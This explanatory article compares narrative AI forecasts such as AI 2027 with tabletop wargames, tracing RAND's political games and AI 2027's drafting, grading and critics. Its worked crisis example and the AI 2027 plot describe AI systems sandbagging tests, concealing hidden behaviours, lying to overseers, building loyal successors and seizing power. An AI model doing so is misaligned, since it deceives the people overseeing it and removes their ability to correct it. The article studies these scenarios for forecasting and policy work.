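# Written and played scenarios of AI futures: how games between humans and AIs differ from narrative forecasts

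## What separates a written scenario from a played one

A scenario is a description of how events might unfold. Armies, companies and governments have long used scenarios to prepare for situations nobody has experienced yet, and researchers now use them to think about advanced artificial intelligence. An author or a team writing together can decide everything that happens in a scenario, or several people can each take a role, such as a president or the head of an AI company, and events follow from their decisions. People use the terms for these methods inconsistently, so the terms need defining first.

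A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can prove right or wrong. It usually has a date and, if the forecaster is careful, a probability, such as a 30% chance that some law passes before 2029. A scenario is a weaker claim that events could happen a certain way. Not everyone makes this distinction. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007), a review in the journal *Foresight*, counts almost all forecasting methods as scenario methods, whether or not they produce a story, because its authors saw no point in arguing for a narrower definition.

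A narrative forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of what its author thinks is most likely to happen, and the author decides what everyone in it does. The best-known one about AI is AI 2027, published in 2025. Such a story can read like science fiction, but novelists and scriptwriters have to entertain. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) sees no reason to think that what entertains people also guides them well.

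A played scenario is a course of events that several players produce together. Each player has a role, a goal and some private information. A tabletop exercise is a played scenario in which the players work by discussion in timed rounds. A facilitator runs the exercise and decides what the players' moves bring about, which is called adjudication. The organisers may also introduce events, called injects, regardless of what the players have done. Both written and played scenarios can have branches, which are points where the scenario splits into different continuations.

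### Origins at RAND

Both forms owe much to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force in the early Cold War. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, credits the RAND strategist Herman Kahn with refining scenario planning after the Second World War. The scenarios in Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* followed an atomic war well past the first exchange. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, they assessed casualties and described how ordinary people would live and rebuild. *The Use of Scenarios*, an essay from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later co-founded, concedes that a scenario may contain paranoid ideas. Its test is plausibility, which it calls "often a difficult judgment". A narrative forecast has to meet a higher standard, because its author presents the story as the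 most likely course, not just a believable one.

Played scenarios about world politics came out of a dispute at RAND, which Emery (2021) reconstructs from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. In 1954 RAND's mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" in which a few players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. Fixed rules determined the result of every move. In the simplest case, a hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. In one play, the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who controlled a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both.

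RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and made their own. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956, the last time with thirteen people from RAND and the State Department who played almost full-time for a month. Area specialists played governments, could attempt anything feasible, and submitted their moves in writing to referees. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games.

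Emery attributes the contrast to realism, arguing that the social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions. He may be right, but the comparison is weak because the two games had different rules and different players, and each was played only a few times. Emery himself grants that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. He also cites Reid Pauly's study of 26 later games, many of them based on the social scientists' model, in which players crossed the nuclear threshold only twice. So the restraint was not a fluke of the social scientists' four plays, though nobody ran the mathematicians' more rigid game 26 times for comparison. The evidence does support the inference that a game's design strongly affects how it ends.

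In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described the social scientists' method after their division had spent five years developing it. They valued it for teaching, for testing strategies before they are tried in practice, and for finding problems that deserve research, but did not list forecasting among its benefits. In *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) noted that outsiders still raised their eyebrows at "grown men playing such games".

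### One crisis, written and then played

Suppose that an AI laboratory finds signs that its newest model is misaligned, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The nearest rival is three months behind. One author might tell it like this:

> In March 2028, researchers at the laboratory discover that their newest model has been deliberately giving weak answers in tests of its research ability. A proper investigation would take four months, and the rival is three months behind. The chief executive allows three weeks. The safety team retrains the model until the weak answers stop, but cannot tell whether the goal behind them is gone. In April the model goes back to designing its successor. In June the government learns from a newspaper what happened.

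The story is coherent, but every step in it is one person's guess, including how long the executive would wait, what the retraining achieved, and who kept quiet and until when.

In a played scenario, four people might sit at a table with a facilitator. Each player has read a public briefing with the opening facts and holds a private card. They talk for twenty minutes, in pairs or together, and then each hands the facilitator a written move that the others do not see.

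| Player | Goal | Private information | Secret move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of the laboratory | Stay ahead of the rival | Investors will leave if the next model slips by more than two months | Pause the model for three weeks and tell nobody outside |
| Chief executive of the rival | Overtake the laboratory | The rival is really five weeks behind, not three months | Call publicly for both companies to pause, expecting a refusal |
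| National security adviser | Keep the country's lead and avoid a scandal | An employee has already reported the finding | Stay silent and see whether the laboratory comes forward |
| The AI, in the hands of a human player | Keep its present goals through retraining | The researchers have noticed only one of two hidden behaviours | Admit to that one, blame a training error and offer to help write new tests |

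The facilitator combines the players' moves. She gives the safety team a 60% chance of believing the AI's explanation, rolls a four on a ten-sided die, and rules that the team believes it. The next round opens in a position that no player was aiming for. The laboratory is under public pressure to announce a pause that it has secretly begun. The rival has proposed a truce that would hurt the rival itself if anyone accepted. The adviser takes the laboratory's silence for a cover-up, and the AI is helping to write the tests that will determine what happens to it.

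A written worked example also has a single author, so it can show how the game works but not the surprise of playing it. In a real game, four people would have filled in the last column.

### Five differences

The most obvious difference is who chooses the moves. In a written scenario, one author decides what both the executive and the rival do, while in a game the person playing the rival is trying to win. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that when many agents interact and their options are poorly known, there are more possibilities than one expert can think through. They add that conflict pushes players towards ideas they would not otherwise have. However, some of their players knew little about what the head of an AI laboratory wants or can do, and a badly informed player is guessing as an author would, with less preparation. Players'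 instructions also matter. At RAND, the Soviet and European teams had to predict what their governments would do and act accordingly, while the American team could test whatever strategy it thought best.

An author can write that the adviser has heard about the finding and the executive has not, but the author knows what every character knows and cannot forget it. This makes it tempting to keep characters ignorant exactly where the plot needs it. RAND's social scientists built secrecy into their game. A player named the people who should learn of a move, and the referee could overrule the choice, leak part of the move or pass on a false version. The mathematicians played with their boards in view of one another, and staff of the laboratory that hosted their game complained that this turned it into "just a game".

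Someone also has to decide what the moves lead to. The mathematicians used tables. Avin and colleagues relied on the facilitator's judgement in their looser games, with an occasional random number, while in a more structured version players allot scarce AI "talent" to projects and roll one die for each unit. RAND's social scientists added a "Committee on Nature" to supply events no government controls, such as famines, popular disturbances and the deaths of important people. The outcome of a game therefore always depends partly on whoever designs or runs it. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their looser games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world, and they finish with a debrief in which players can record disagreements with the rulings. The author of a narrative makes similar rulings in nearly every sentence, without any players to object.

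A game can also, in principle, be repeated. An author who starts again can revise the scenario or add a branch, but it still comes from the same person. A facilitator can bring in new players or return the old ones to an earlier decision. The RAND rules, for example, allowed the referee to go back to any move and play on from a different one. It is unclear whether the results count as evidence, since a new group changes many things at once. Shubik and Brewer's *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (1971) reports the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, and the opposite complaint that rigid games exclude any branch the designer did not foresee. As late as 1990, Niblack and Kanter's *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* described a game that organisers could rerun with key variables changed, and noted that political-military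 games did not typically allow this.

Dated predictions and probabilities appear mainly in written scenarios. A reader can check in May whether a claim like "In April the model goes back to work" came true. Games have dates too, but they only track time within the game. In the games of Avin and colleagues, the organisers set each turn to stand for one or two years, and a player who builds a dangerous system in the turn for 2031 has not predicted anything about 2031. RAND's players found that real news kept interfering with their early games, so they set the later ones slightly in the future. Participants also don't normally state how likely a game's final position is. Some probabilities are given during play, like the 60% above, but they concern a single ruling.

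### The odds against any single story

Take a narrative forecast of ten steps, and suppose its author is good enough that each step is 80% likely given all the steps before it. The probability of the whole story is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a written scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. At 90% a step, the chance is 35%, and with twenty steps at 80%, it is roughly 1%. The steps need not be independent, because each step's probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Psychology experiments have shown that added detail tends to make a story feel more convincing, but it can never make the story more probable.

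A story with an 11% chance of coming true may still be the best single story available. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with two possible results, and the likelier result always has an 80% chance, whatever came before. There are then 1,024 possible histories. The author's story, which takes the likelier result at every step, has a probability of 11%, while any history that departs from it at exactly one step has a probability under 3%. But there are ten such histories, so exactly one departure (27%) is much more likely than none. A reader can expect the author to be wrong at about two of the ten steps but can't tell in advance which two.

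This is also why the story can be useful. Its ending may be much more likely than its path, if many other paths lead to the same outcome. Because the author has to explain how each step leads to the next, a reader who disagrees can dispute a particular step instead of arguing about general optimism or pessimism. The dated steps can also be scored one at a time. Low probability is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario without considering it. Avin and colleagues cite an observation by H. A. DeWeerd, who played on the Western European team at RAND, that readers accept from history what they would have rejected at once as a prediction.

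A single playthrough is no more probable than a single story, and usually less, because a writer picks the likeliest result at every step, while players and dice sometimes produce unlikely ones. Avin and colleagues even advise that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks is only 10% likely. If the ten steps above are decided by chance at the stated odds, a typical playthrough departs from the likeliest path twice, and that exact history has a probability of about 0.7%. Two groups starting from the same briefing would produce the same history only about one time in fifty. A player who treats one vivid game as a forecast makes the same mistake as a reader who treats one story that way. Many playthroughs are more informative because they show how often something happens in the game. How closely that frequency matches the real world depends on the players, the rules and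 the facilitator.

### Schelling's argument for playing

Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist who later won a Nobel prize, argued that games can produce insights that ordinary analysis cannot, which is a reason to play them even if any one playthrough is improbable. The blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length from his 1987 essay on war games, where he made this argument. He allowed that games also motivate people, help them to remember, and let them try out policies that they would not yet propose in earnest, but he did not think these benefits proved his claim. His reason, which he called an impossibility theorem, was that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

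An opponent can supply an item for that list. In the laboratory example, an author who thinks of the rival only as a source of time pressure will never consider an insincere offer of a truce, but a person playing the rival may think of it within minutes. Game designers have been surprised in a similar way. In a first-hand account in the archive of WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, a participant in early crisis games recalls thinking that it would be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was set up to study Strategic Air Command headquarters because the war was expected to reach it quickly, but after many games, nothing much had ever happened there.

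Schelling's argument is sound, but it is about one person working alone, and a co-author or hostile reviewer also brings a second mind to a written scenario. A player adds a constant motive to look for damaging moves, and can move again after seeing the response. The argument doesn't show that the surprises will be likely ones, and all the players can overlook the same possibility. RAND's social scientists had diplomats, economists and physicists on hand, including Kahn, but according to Emery their game left out nuclear accidents and launches that begin with a misperception.

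## AI 2027: a narrative forecast drafted with the help of games

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company from the middle of 2025 until it builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Near the end the story splits into two endings, and humanity survives in only one. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published the scenario in April 2025. It is a narrative forecast, but its authors also took ideas from games they played while writing it. The method goes back to a blog post that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote four years earlier.

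### A story written one year at a time

In June 2021 Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised a two-day online workshop for AI Impacts, a think tank that studies the future of AI. Participants wrote short histories of the future, called vignettes, and then criticised the implausible parts of one another's. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) suggested asking, for example, whether the US government would have done something by then. In a 2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalled that many participants wrote about a day in a character's life, while he and a few others wrote a timeline with dates.

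Kokotajlo expanded his own timeline into *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact when writing 2023, and continued this way year by year. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as storytellers usually do. He found the work hard. He had to invent many details, and at several points he kept something he thought implausible because he could think of nothing better.

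The rule also made him answer questions he had not thought of asking. By 2026 in his story, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, so some of them would ask the chatbots about their feelings and politics. He supposed that the chatbots would give inconsistent answers at first. The companies would be embarrassed and train the chatbots to recite an approved line, users would find that boring, and demand would push the companies back towards chatbots with opinions and a personality. He called the result "chatbot class consciousness", and he says he would not have thought of the topic without going through the years in order.

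The post stops at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo had drafted part of 2027, in which AI systems take over from humans, but he found the takeover confusing to write and never finished the draft. He explained this in a later note because he suspected that many readers who expected slow progress had agreed with the story without seeing where it was heading.

### How the 2021 story has held up

In February 2025 an outside reader scored every statement that could count as a prediction in the 2022 to 2024 sections of "What 2026 Looks Like". The results are in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

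| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own bottom row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns because of an addition error.) Overall, 54% of the predictions were right, but the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (something no trend pointed to). One prediction that stood out was that by 2023 AI models would earn back their training costs within about a year. One of the worst misses was that the AI chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built many new factories. The technical predictions generally did better than the social ones.

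These scores are rough, because the reader spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the statements, such as "The hype is building", could hardly have turned out false. The reader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's who later co-wrote AI 2027.

Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had written that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer in "bureaucracies", where several copies divide up a task and check one another. These closely resemble the AI agents that companies now sell. He had also correctly predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026, but he was wrong about how developers would train them. In his story, developers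 train language models on large numbers of games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy, whereas real developers used programming, mathematics and web research.

Kokotajlo's largest error in the 2021 story was about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and one group of American conservatives runs its own email, payments and social network. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the effect would be hard for outsiders to see. Some other events happened sooner than he predicted. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later rewrote AI 2027, pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022 rather than 2024, and that an AI played Diplomacy well three years earlier than in the story.

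This is a good record for a five-year story about a technology that hardly anyone was following, but it is limited evidence for the accuracy of AI 2027. By Kokotajlo's own count, the 2021 story covers a few steps, from models that predict text to chatbots, to models that reason in writing, to agents. AI 2027 covers more steps in fewer years, including AIs taking over AI research. Kokotajlo never published the part of the 2021 story that would have tested his ability to forecast that. When asked how much the record should change a sceptic's mind, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

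### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post in roughly two months of half-time work, while AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on it by themselves for the first couple of months, then Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined them. Alexander joined towards the end.

AI 2027 kept the old rule but used shorter periods. The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending.

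The team extended existing trends to estimate the quantities in the story, and built separate forecasts of computing power, when key AI abilities would arrive, and how fast progress would go after that. Politics was harder to forecast because there were no trends to extend. An early draft had California passing SB 1047, an AI safety bill that its governor in fact vetoed. The team did not have to predict the 2024 presidential election because it would be over before they published. For 2028, they asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew who would win, and chose Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that readers should not make much of this choice. But readers can't tell from the story that the computing figures rest on months of research while the election result was a guess.

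When the team reached 2027, the year in the story when AIs begin to speed up AI research, they stopped writing and played what Kokotajlo calls wargames. They then continued the story, using what had come up in the games. According to the project's website, there were more than a dozen such exercises with hundreds of people. Elsewhere, the team says there were about 25 exercises.

The team had a full draft in December 2024. They sent it out for comment, and more than 100 people replied, including congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Over the next months, the writers worked through the comments while Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more enjoyable. The team writes on the project's website that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours." Kokotajlo maintains that the rewriting changed the style but not the events.

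The first version had only the ending in which humanity dies. The writers added the other ending, after several attempts, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They wrote it with that outcome in mind, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of 2021 and makes it a weaker forecast than the first ending.

### The plot

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, which the authors invented to avoid singling out a real firm. It focuses on AIs that are good at AI research, because they help it build the next AI faster. China gathers its own effort around a company called DeepCent and steals one of OpenBrain's models. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human. By autumn it has Agent-4, which makes OpenBrain's research about 50 times as fast.

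Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this but no proof, and the news leaks to the press. The Oversight Committee, a small group of company leaders and government officials, must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it does, but DeepCent is only two months behind and may take the lead if it doesn't.

In the race ending, the Committee continues using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company, and the American government comes to depend on Agent-5's advice. After an arms race, the United States and China make peace on terms that their AIs propose, under which the two AIs will jointly design a replacement for themselves, Consensus-1, to serve both nations. The AIs instead build it to serve their own goals. Once Consensus-1 controls enough factories and robots to do without people,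 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the Committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models whose reasoning humans can read. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals so that it can stay ahead despite the delay. The resulting superintelligence obeys its overseers. Humanity survives, and the few people on the Committee hold an extraordinary amount of power.

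### The lie detectors

Kokotajlo's favourite example of something the team learned from a game is the idea of a working lie detector. In one wargame, the players had AIs that were somewhat better than humans at research and thought about 50 times as fast. Some players proposed having these AIs design a polygraph that really worked. The organisers had not considered this, but after thinking it over they decided it was probably possible.

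The game then changed course in two places. The American and Chinese presidents were negotiating a treaty, and advisers on each side wanted to know how to tell whether the other was keeping to it. Now the leaders and cabinets of both countries could sit in front of the machine every day and say whether, as far as they knew, any of their people were breaking the treaty, trying to, or thinking about it. A government could then cheat only if its own chain of command knew nothing. Each side could therefore trust the other's promise, so a treaty that would have been worthless before became possible.

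The president also used the machine to test his own people and found that a number of them were only pretending to be loyal. This led to a domestic crisis, with a coup and then a countercoup.

So within a very short time, one invention made peace between the powers easier and caused order to collapse inside one of them. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team wasn't thinking about such a device until it came up in the game. This illustrates Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. The players not only came up with the device but also decided how to use it, based on what concerned them. One wanted a treaty and used it for that, while another was worried about disloyal staff and used it on them.

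The organisers ruled that such a machine could exist, but the game gave no evidence that it can. Writing a scenario alone can also produce surprises. While he was at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario and noticed that companies which fall a few months behind will suddenly find it in their interest to demand safety rules. He reached this idea, like the one about chatbots, by following his own premises further than he had before, whereas the polygraph came from other people with different concerns.

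The team considered publishing an account of one game, but they wrote the story from scratch and only borrowed from the games. Kokotajlo does not give a reason in the interview, but the purpose of the story suggests one. AI 2027 was meant to be the team's best guess at every step, while a game contains whatever a dozen people happened to do that afternoon, such as a coup that depended on one ruling about polygraphs. A writer starting from scratch can keep the idea of the lie detector and leave out the coup.

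### Checking the story against events

AI 2027 contains many numbers tied to specific dates, so its authors could check it as time passed. Their procedure is to write a detailed course of events, wait, see whether reality is moving in the same direction, and if so estimate how fast it is moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means things take twice as long as in the story.

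In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The table gives some of the comparisons behind this estimate.

| Subject | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
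| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65% depends on how one averages the 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. The authors grouped the predictions by subject and then averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They reasonably preferred the lower, less flattering figures because they care more about what AIs can do than about how many chips the companies own.

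Most of the predictions without numbers held up. The story describes AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and programming agents that begin to change the profession while most of the public doesn't notice. The authors admit that some of what they wrote about 2025 was already true when they published it.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, so they moved the dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

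Six months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the project's newest grading and estimated that reality had moved at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. The change from the previous estimate does not show how much progress sped up, because the team had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, where the story had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They say the biggest numerical error was about public attention, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise in the importance people give to AI. They also consider the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, because in it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and they think they would have heard if that had happened. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about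 six months behind the best American ones was close.

In the same update, the authors give their current expectations for the milestone they watch, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo calculates that it will arrive in mid-2027 if progress stays at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

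The authors now put most weight on a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds programmers up. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's own estimates are that *u* is 2 today, that the doubling time is 5 months, and that *u* will be 20 when the milestone is reached. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

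Counted from August 2026, that is the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting speedup, which nobody knows well. The evaluation organisation METR measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought these figures were too low, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives late 2029 with a starting speedup of 1.1 and about September 2027 with one of 4.

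Brendan Halstead, the third author, gives a 60% probability that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lifland expects it later than the team's model predicts, partly because models of this kind leave things out. In February 2026 his median was still in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. In August the team wrote that their forecasts had become slightly earlier. Since August the authors have forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government slowing AI down will no longer count as a forecasting error.

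### Criticisms and replies

A common complaint about AI 2027 is that it sounds certain. Kokotajlo agrees that the probability of exactly this story is extremely small, for the reason shown in the earlier multiplication example. He replies that the story is one of many possible paths, that events will still probably resemble it broadly, and that the best remedy is for other people to write more scenarios. The project offers $2,500 for a good alternative. An earlier contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

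The complaint is stronger than this reply suggests, because some of the forecasters involved expected events to come later than they do in the story. AI 2027 places the arrival of a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm that worked on the project's estimates, expected it to take about three times as long as the project's own people did. These forecasts need not contradict the story, since the most likely year can be earlier than the median. If the chances are 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, with the rest spread over later decades, then 2027 is the most likely single year, even though the chance of arrival does not reach 50% until after 2029. But few readers of a story with a year in its title will distinguish the most likely year from the median.

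titotal, a pseudonymous critic on the web forum LessWrong, went after the mathematics. According to jasmi.news, titotal argued that errors in the timelines model had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. The model relied on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given rate of success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For years this length has doubled at fairly regular intervals. The model gave much of its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about 4, and the sum of all of them is finite:

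5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On that curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at a second or at a week, so an early date comes mostly from the assumption about the curve rather than from the measurements.

The team has a reason to expect some such acceleration. An AI that could do everything a human can would not fail at a task merely because it was long, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. This argument doesn't establish when it bends or how sharply. The team has since conceded much of the criticism. In the February grading, they admitted that a graph they had shared was drawn wrongly. Time horizons have grown at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph and 104% of the pace predicted by the correct curve. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they write that the method has "huge weaknesses", that nobody knows which time horizon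 would amount to an Automated Coder, and that people's views on the shape of the curve differ enough to produce vastly different predictions. This is close to what titotal had said. Lifland had distrusted the model from the start. Its date for the superhuman programmer was December 2028, his was 2030, and he now thinks his own looks better.

Other critics, less concerned with the dates, argue that the story hides how much people can still change and that its authors' credentials make doom look inevitable. The two endings partly answer this criticism, since both depend on one human decision. But a handful of people in one room make that decision, in the autumn of 2027. Until then the story has no branches and no serious regulation of AI, which Kokotajlo describes as the team's reading of the trends. The story shows little that a voter or a member of Congress could do, and on this point the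 critics are right about the text. The team later wrote a second scenario in which governments act early.

A prediction can also help to bring itself about. AI systems learn from text on the internet, so a model trained on stories in which AIs seize power might learn to do the same. Kokotajlo thinks that a company whose AI could go wrong in this way has deeper problems. He compares it to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery, which would still be unsafe to board after the raccoons were removed. This is a good argument against relying on filtering such stories out of the training data, but it doesn't show that the stories have no effect, and even a small effect could matter for a system that was nearly safe.

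Kokotajlo is more troubled by what human readers may do, and he admits that the worry sometimes keeps him awake. AI companies could show AI 2027 to investors to raise money, or point to DeepCent as a reason to cut corners on safety. He answers that the companies would have found some other excuse, and that the public cannot avoid a danger that nobody will describe. This answer assumes that the story is too weak to influence the companies but strong enough to influence the public. Both could be true if the companies had already made up their minds and most of the public had hardly heard of the subject, but he offers no evidence for this.

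### Giving odds on another person's scenario

Besides making predictions, scenarios can help people find where they disagree. Two people who disagree about AI often argue using phrases like "fast takeoff", and may find out after an hour that they meant different things by them. If each writes even a one-page scenario with dates, they can compare the two and look for where they start to differ.

Lifland and others turned this into a workshop and released the materials in March 2024. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then read one another's scenarios and said when they would expect superintelligence if they saw a given scenario come true up to stage three. They also said what probability they would then give to AI disempowering humanity and to a good future.

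Suppose Ana writes a scenario that ends with AIs in control, and Ben puts the probability of that outcome at 10%. Ben goes through the stages of her scenario instead of arguing with her about the number.

| What Ben supposes has happened | His probability that AIs take control |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Ana's stage 1: AI agents do most programming | 12% |
| Stage 2: one company automates its research | 15% |
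| Stage 3: the company hides a failed safety test | 55% |

Ben hardly cares about the first two stages. Once he supposes that a company has hidden a failed test, he agrees with Ana about where things are going. They disagree about whether a company would do that, and they can look for evidence on it. If his number had stayed at 15% to the end, they would have disagreed about what follows from her events, and the likelihood of those events wouldn't have mattered much.

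Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more out of the writing than the discussion. A student group that ran its own version left out the conditional probabilities and thought this improved the event. The questions are clever but tiring, and there is little evidence that people benefit from answering them.

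### Testing a policy by writing it out

A writer can also start from a policy and try to tell a believable story in which it makes the world better. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended testing every serious proposal this way. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests. If the story works only because somebody ignores an obvious opportunity, the policy has a flaw.

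Some proposals turn out to be empty. A person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, on trying to write the first scene, that they have nothing in mind beyond approving of democracy. Others rest on a bad comparison. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but someone writing a story in which AI soon does all office work has to say which jobs the retrained people move into and how long it will be before AI can do those too. The plan to beat China to AGI leaves open what the winner would do with a year's lead, a question the essayist Gwern has asked. The winner could attack the other side's computers, sell it the technology, or do nothing and enjoy the growth.

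The project's best example comes from a scenario its own team was writing, in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that programs better than any human. When the team reached the agreement in the story, they saw that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to it, since much of the technology for doing so does not exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme, starting years earlier in the story, to develop it. This also changed what they recommend governments do now. In the wargame, the players had filled the same gap with lie detectors.

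The test can be unfair. The project applies it to laws that make AI companies pay for the damage they cause, and finds that such a law would do very little in the autumn of 2027, with Agent-4 under suspicion and DeepCent two months behind. But a supporter of the law may be worried about criminals who misuse AI, or may claim only that it helps a bit. The project accepts both defences and says that the test suits grand plans best. Passing the test shows only that a proposal could work in one plausible future. The project also concedes that a story draws attention to details that don't matter, takes longer to read than a list of principles, and can make its writer overconfident, because people judge events to be more likely once they have imagined them vividly.

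One reader objected that some leaders act on pride or on a whim rather than in their own interests. The authors allow this as long as the writer gives a reason for it. In a footnote, they recommend their own tabletop exercise as a way to get stories in which people follow their interests, because each player is pursuing the goals of a role.

In 2025 Kokotajlo planned to add a scenario of recommended policy to AI 2027 as a further branch. AI Futures Project instead published it as a separate work, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but treats it as plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments step in to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the plan is at its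 core an arms control deal. The two countries regulate the most advanced AI together, so that each can take its time over safety without fearing that the other is racing ahead.

A scenario written to test a policy gives readers reason to look for characters who don't act in their own interests. In a comment under the announcement, one reader asked why the American government in the story never takes over the AI companies. The public dislikes the companies, the presidential candidates are competing to sound tough on AI, and the government has the legal power to act. A person playing the president in a game might well try a takeover in the first round.

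## AI 202X: a game between humans and AGIs written by one author

In AI 2027, a powerful AI either obeys its overseers or pursues goals that have nothing to do with people. In 2025 StanislavKrym, a user of the web forum LessWrong, rewrote the story so that some of the AIs care about humanity but disagree with their owners, and with one another, about how people should live. The title of the post, AI 202X, describes it as a game between humans and AGIs (artificial general intelligences), which are AIs about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. The post has players, goals, moves and a few payoffs, but StanislavKrym chose every move, so it is a written scenario rather than a played one.

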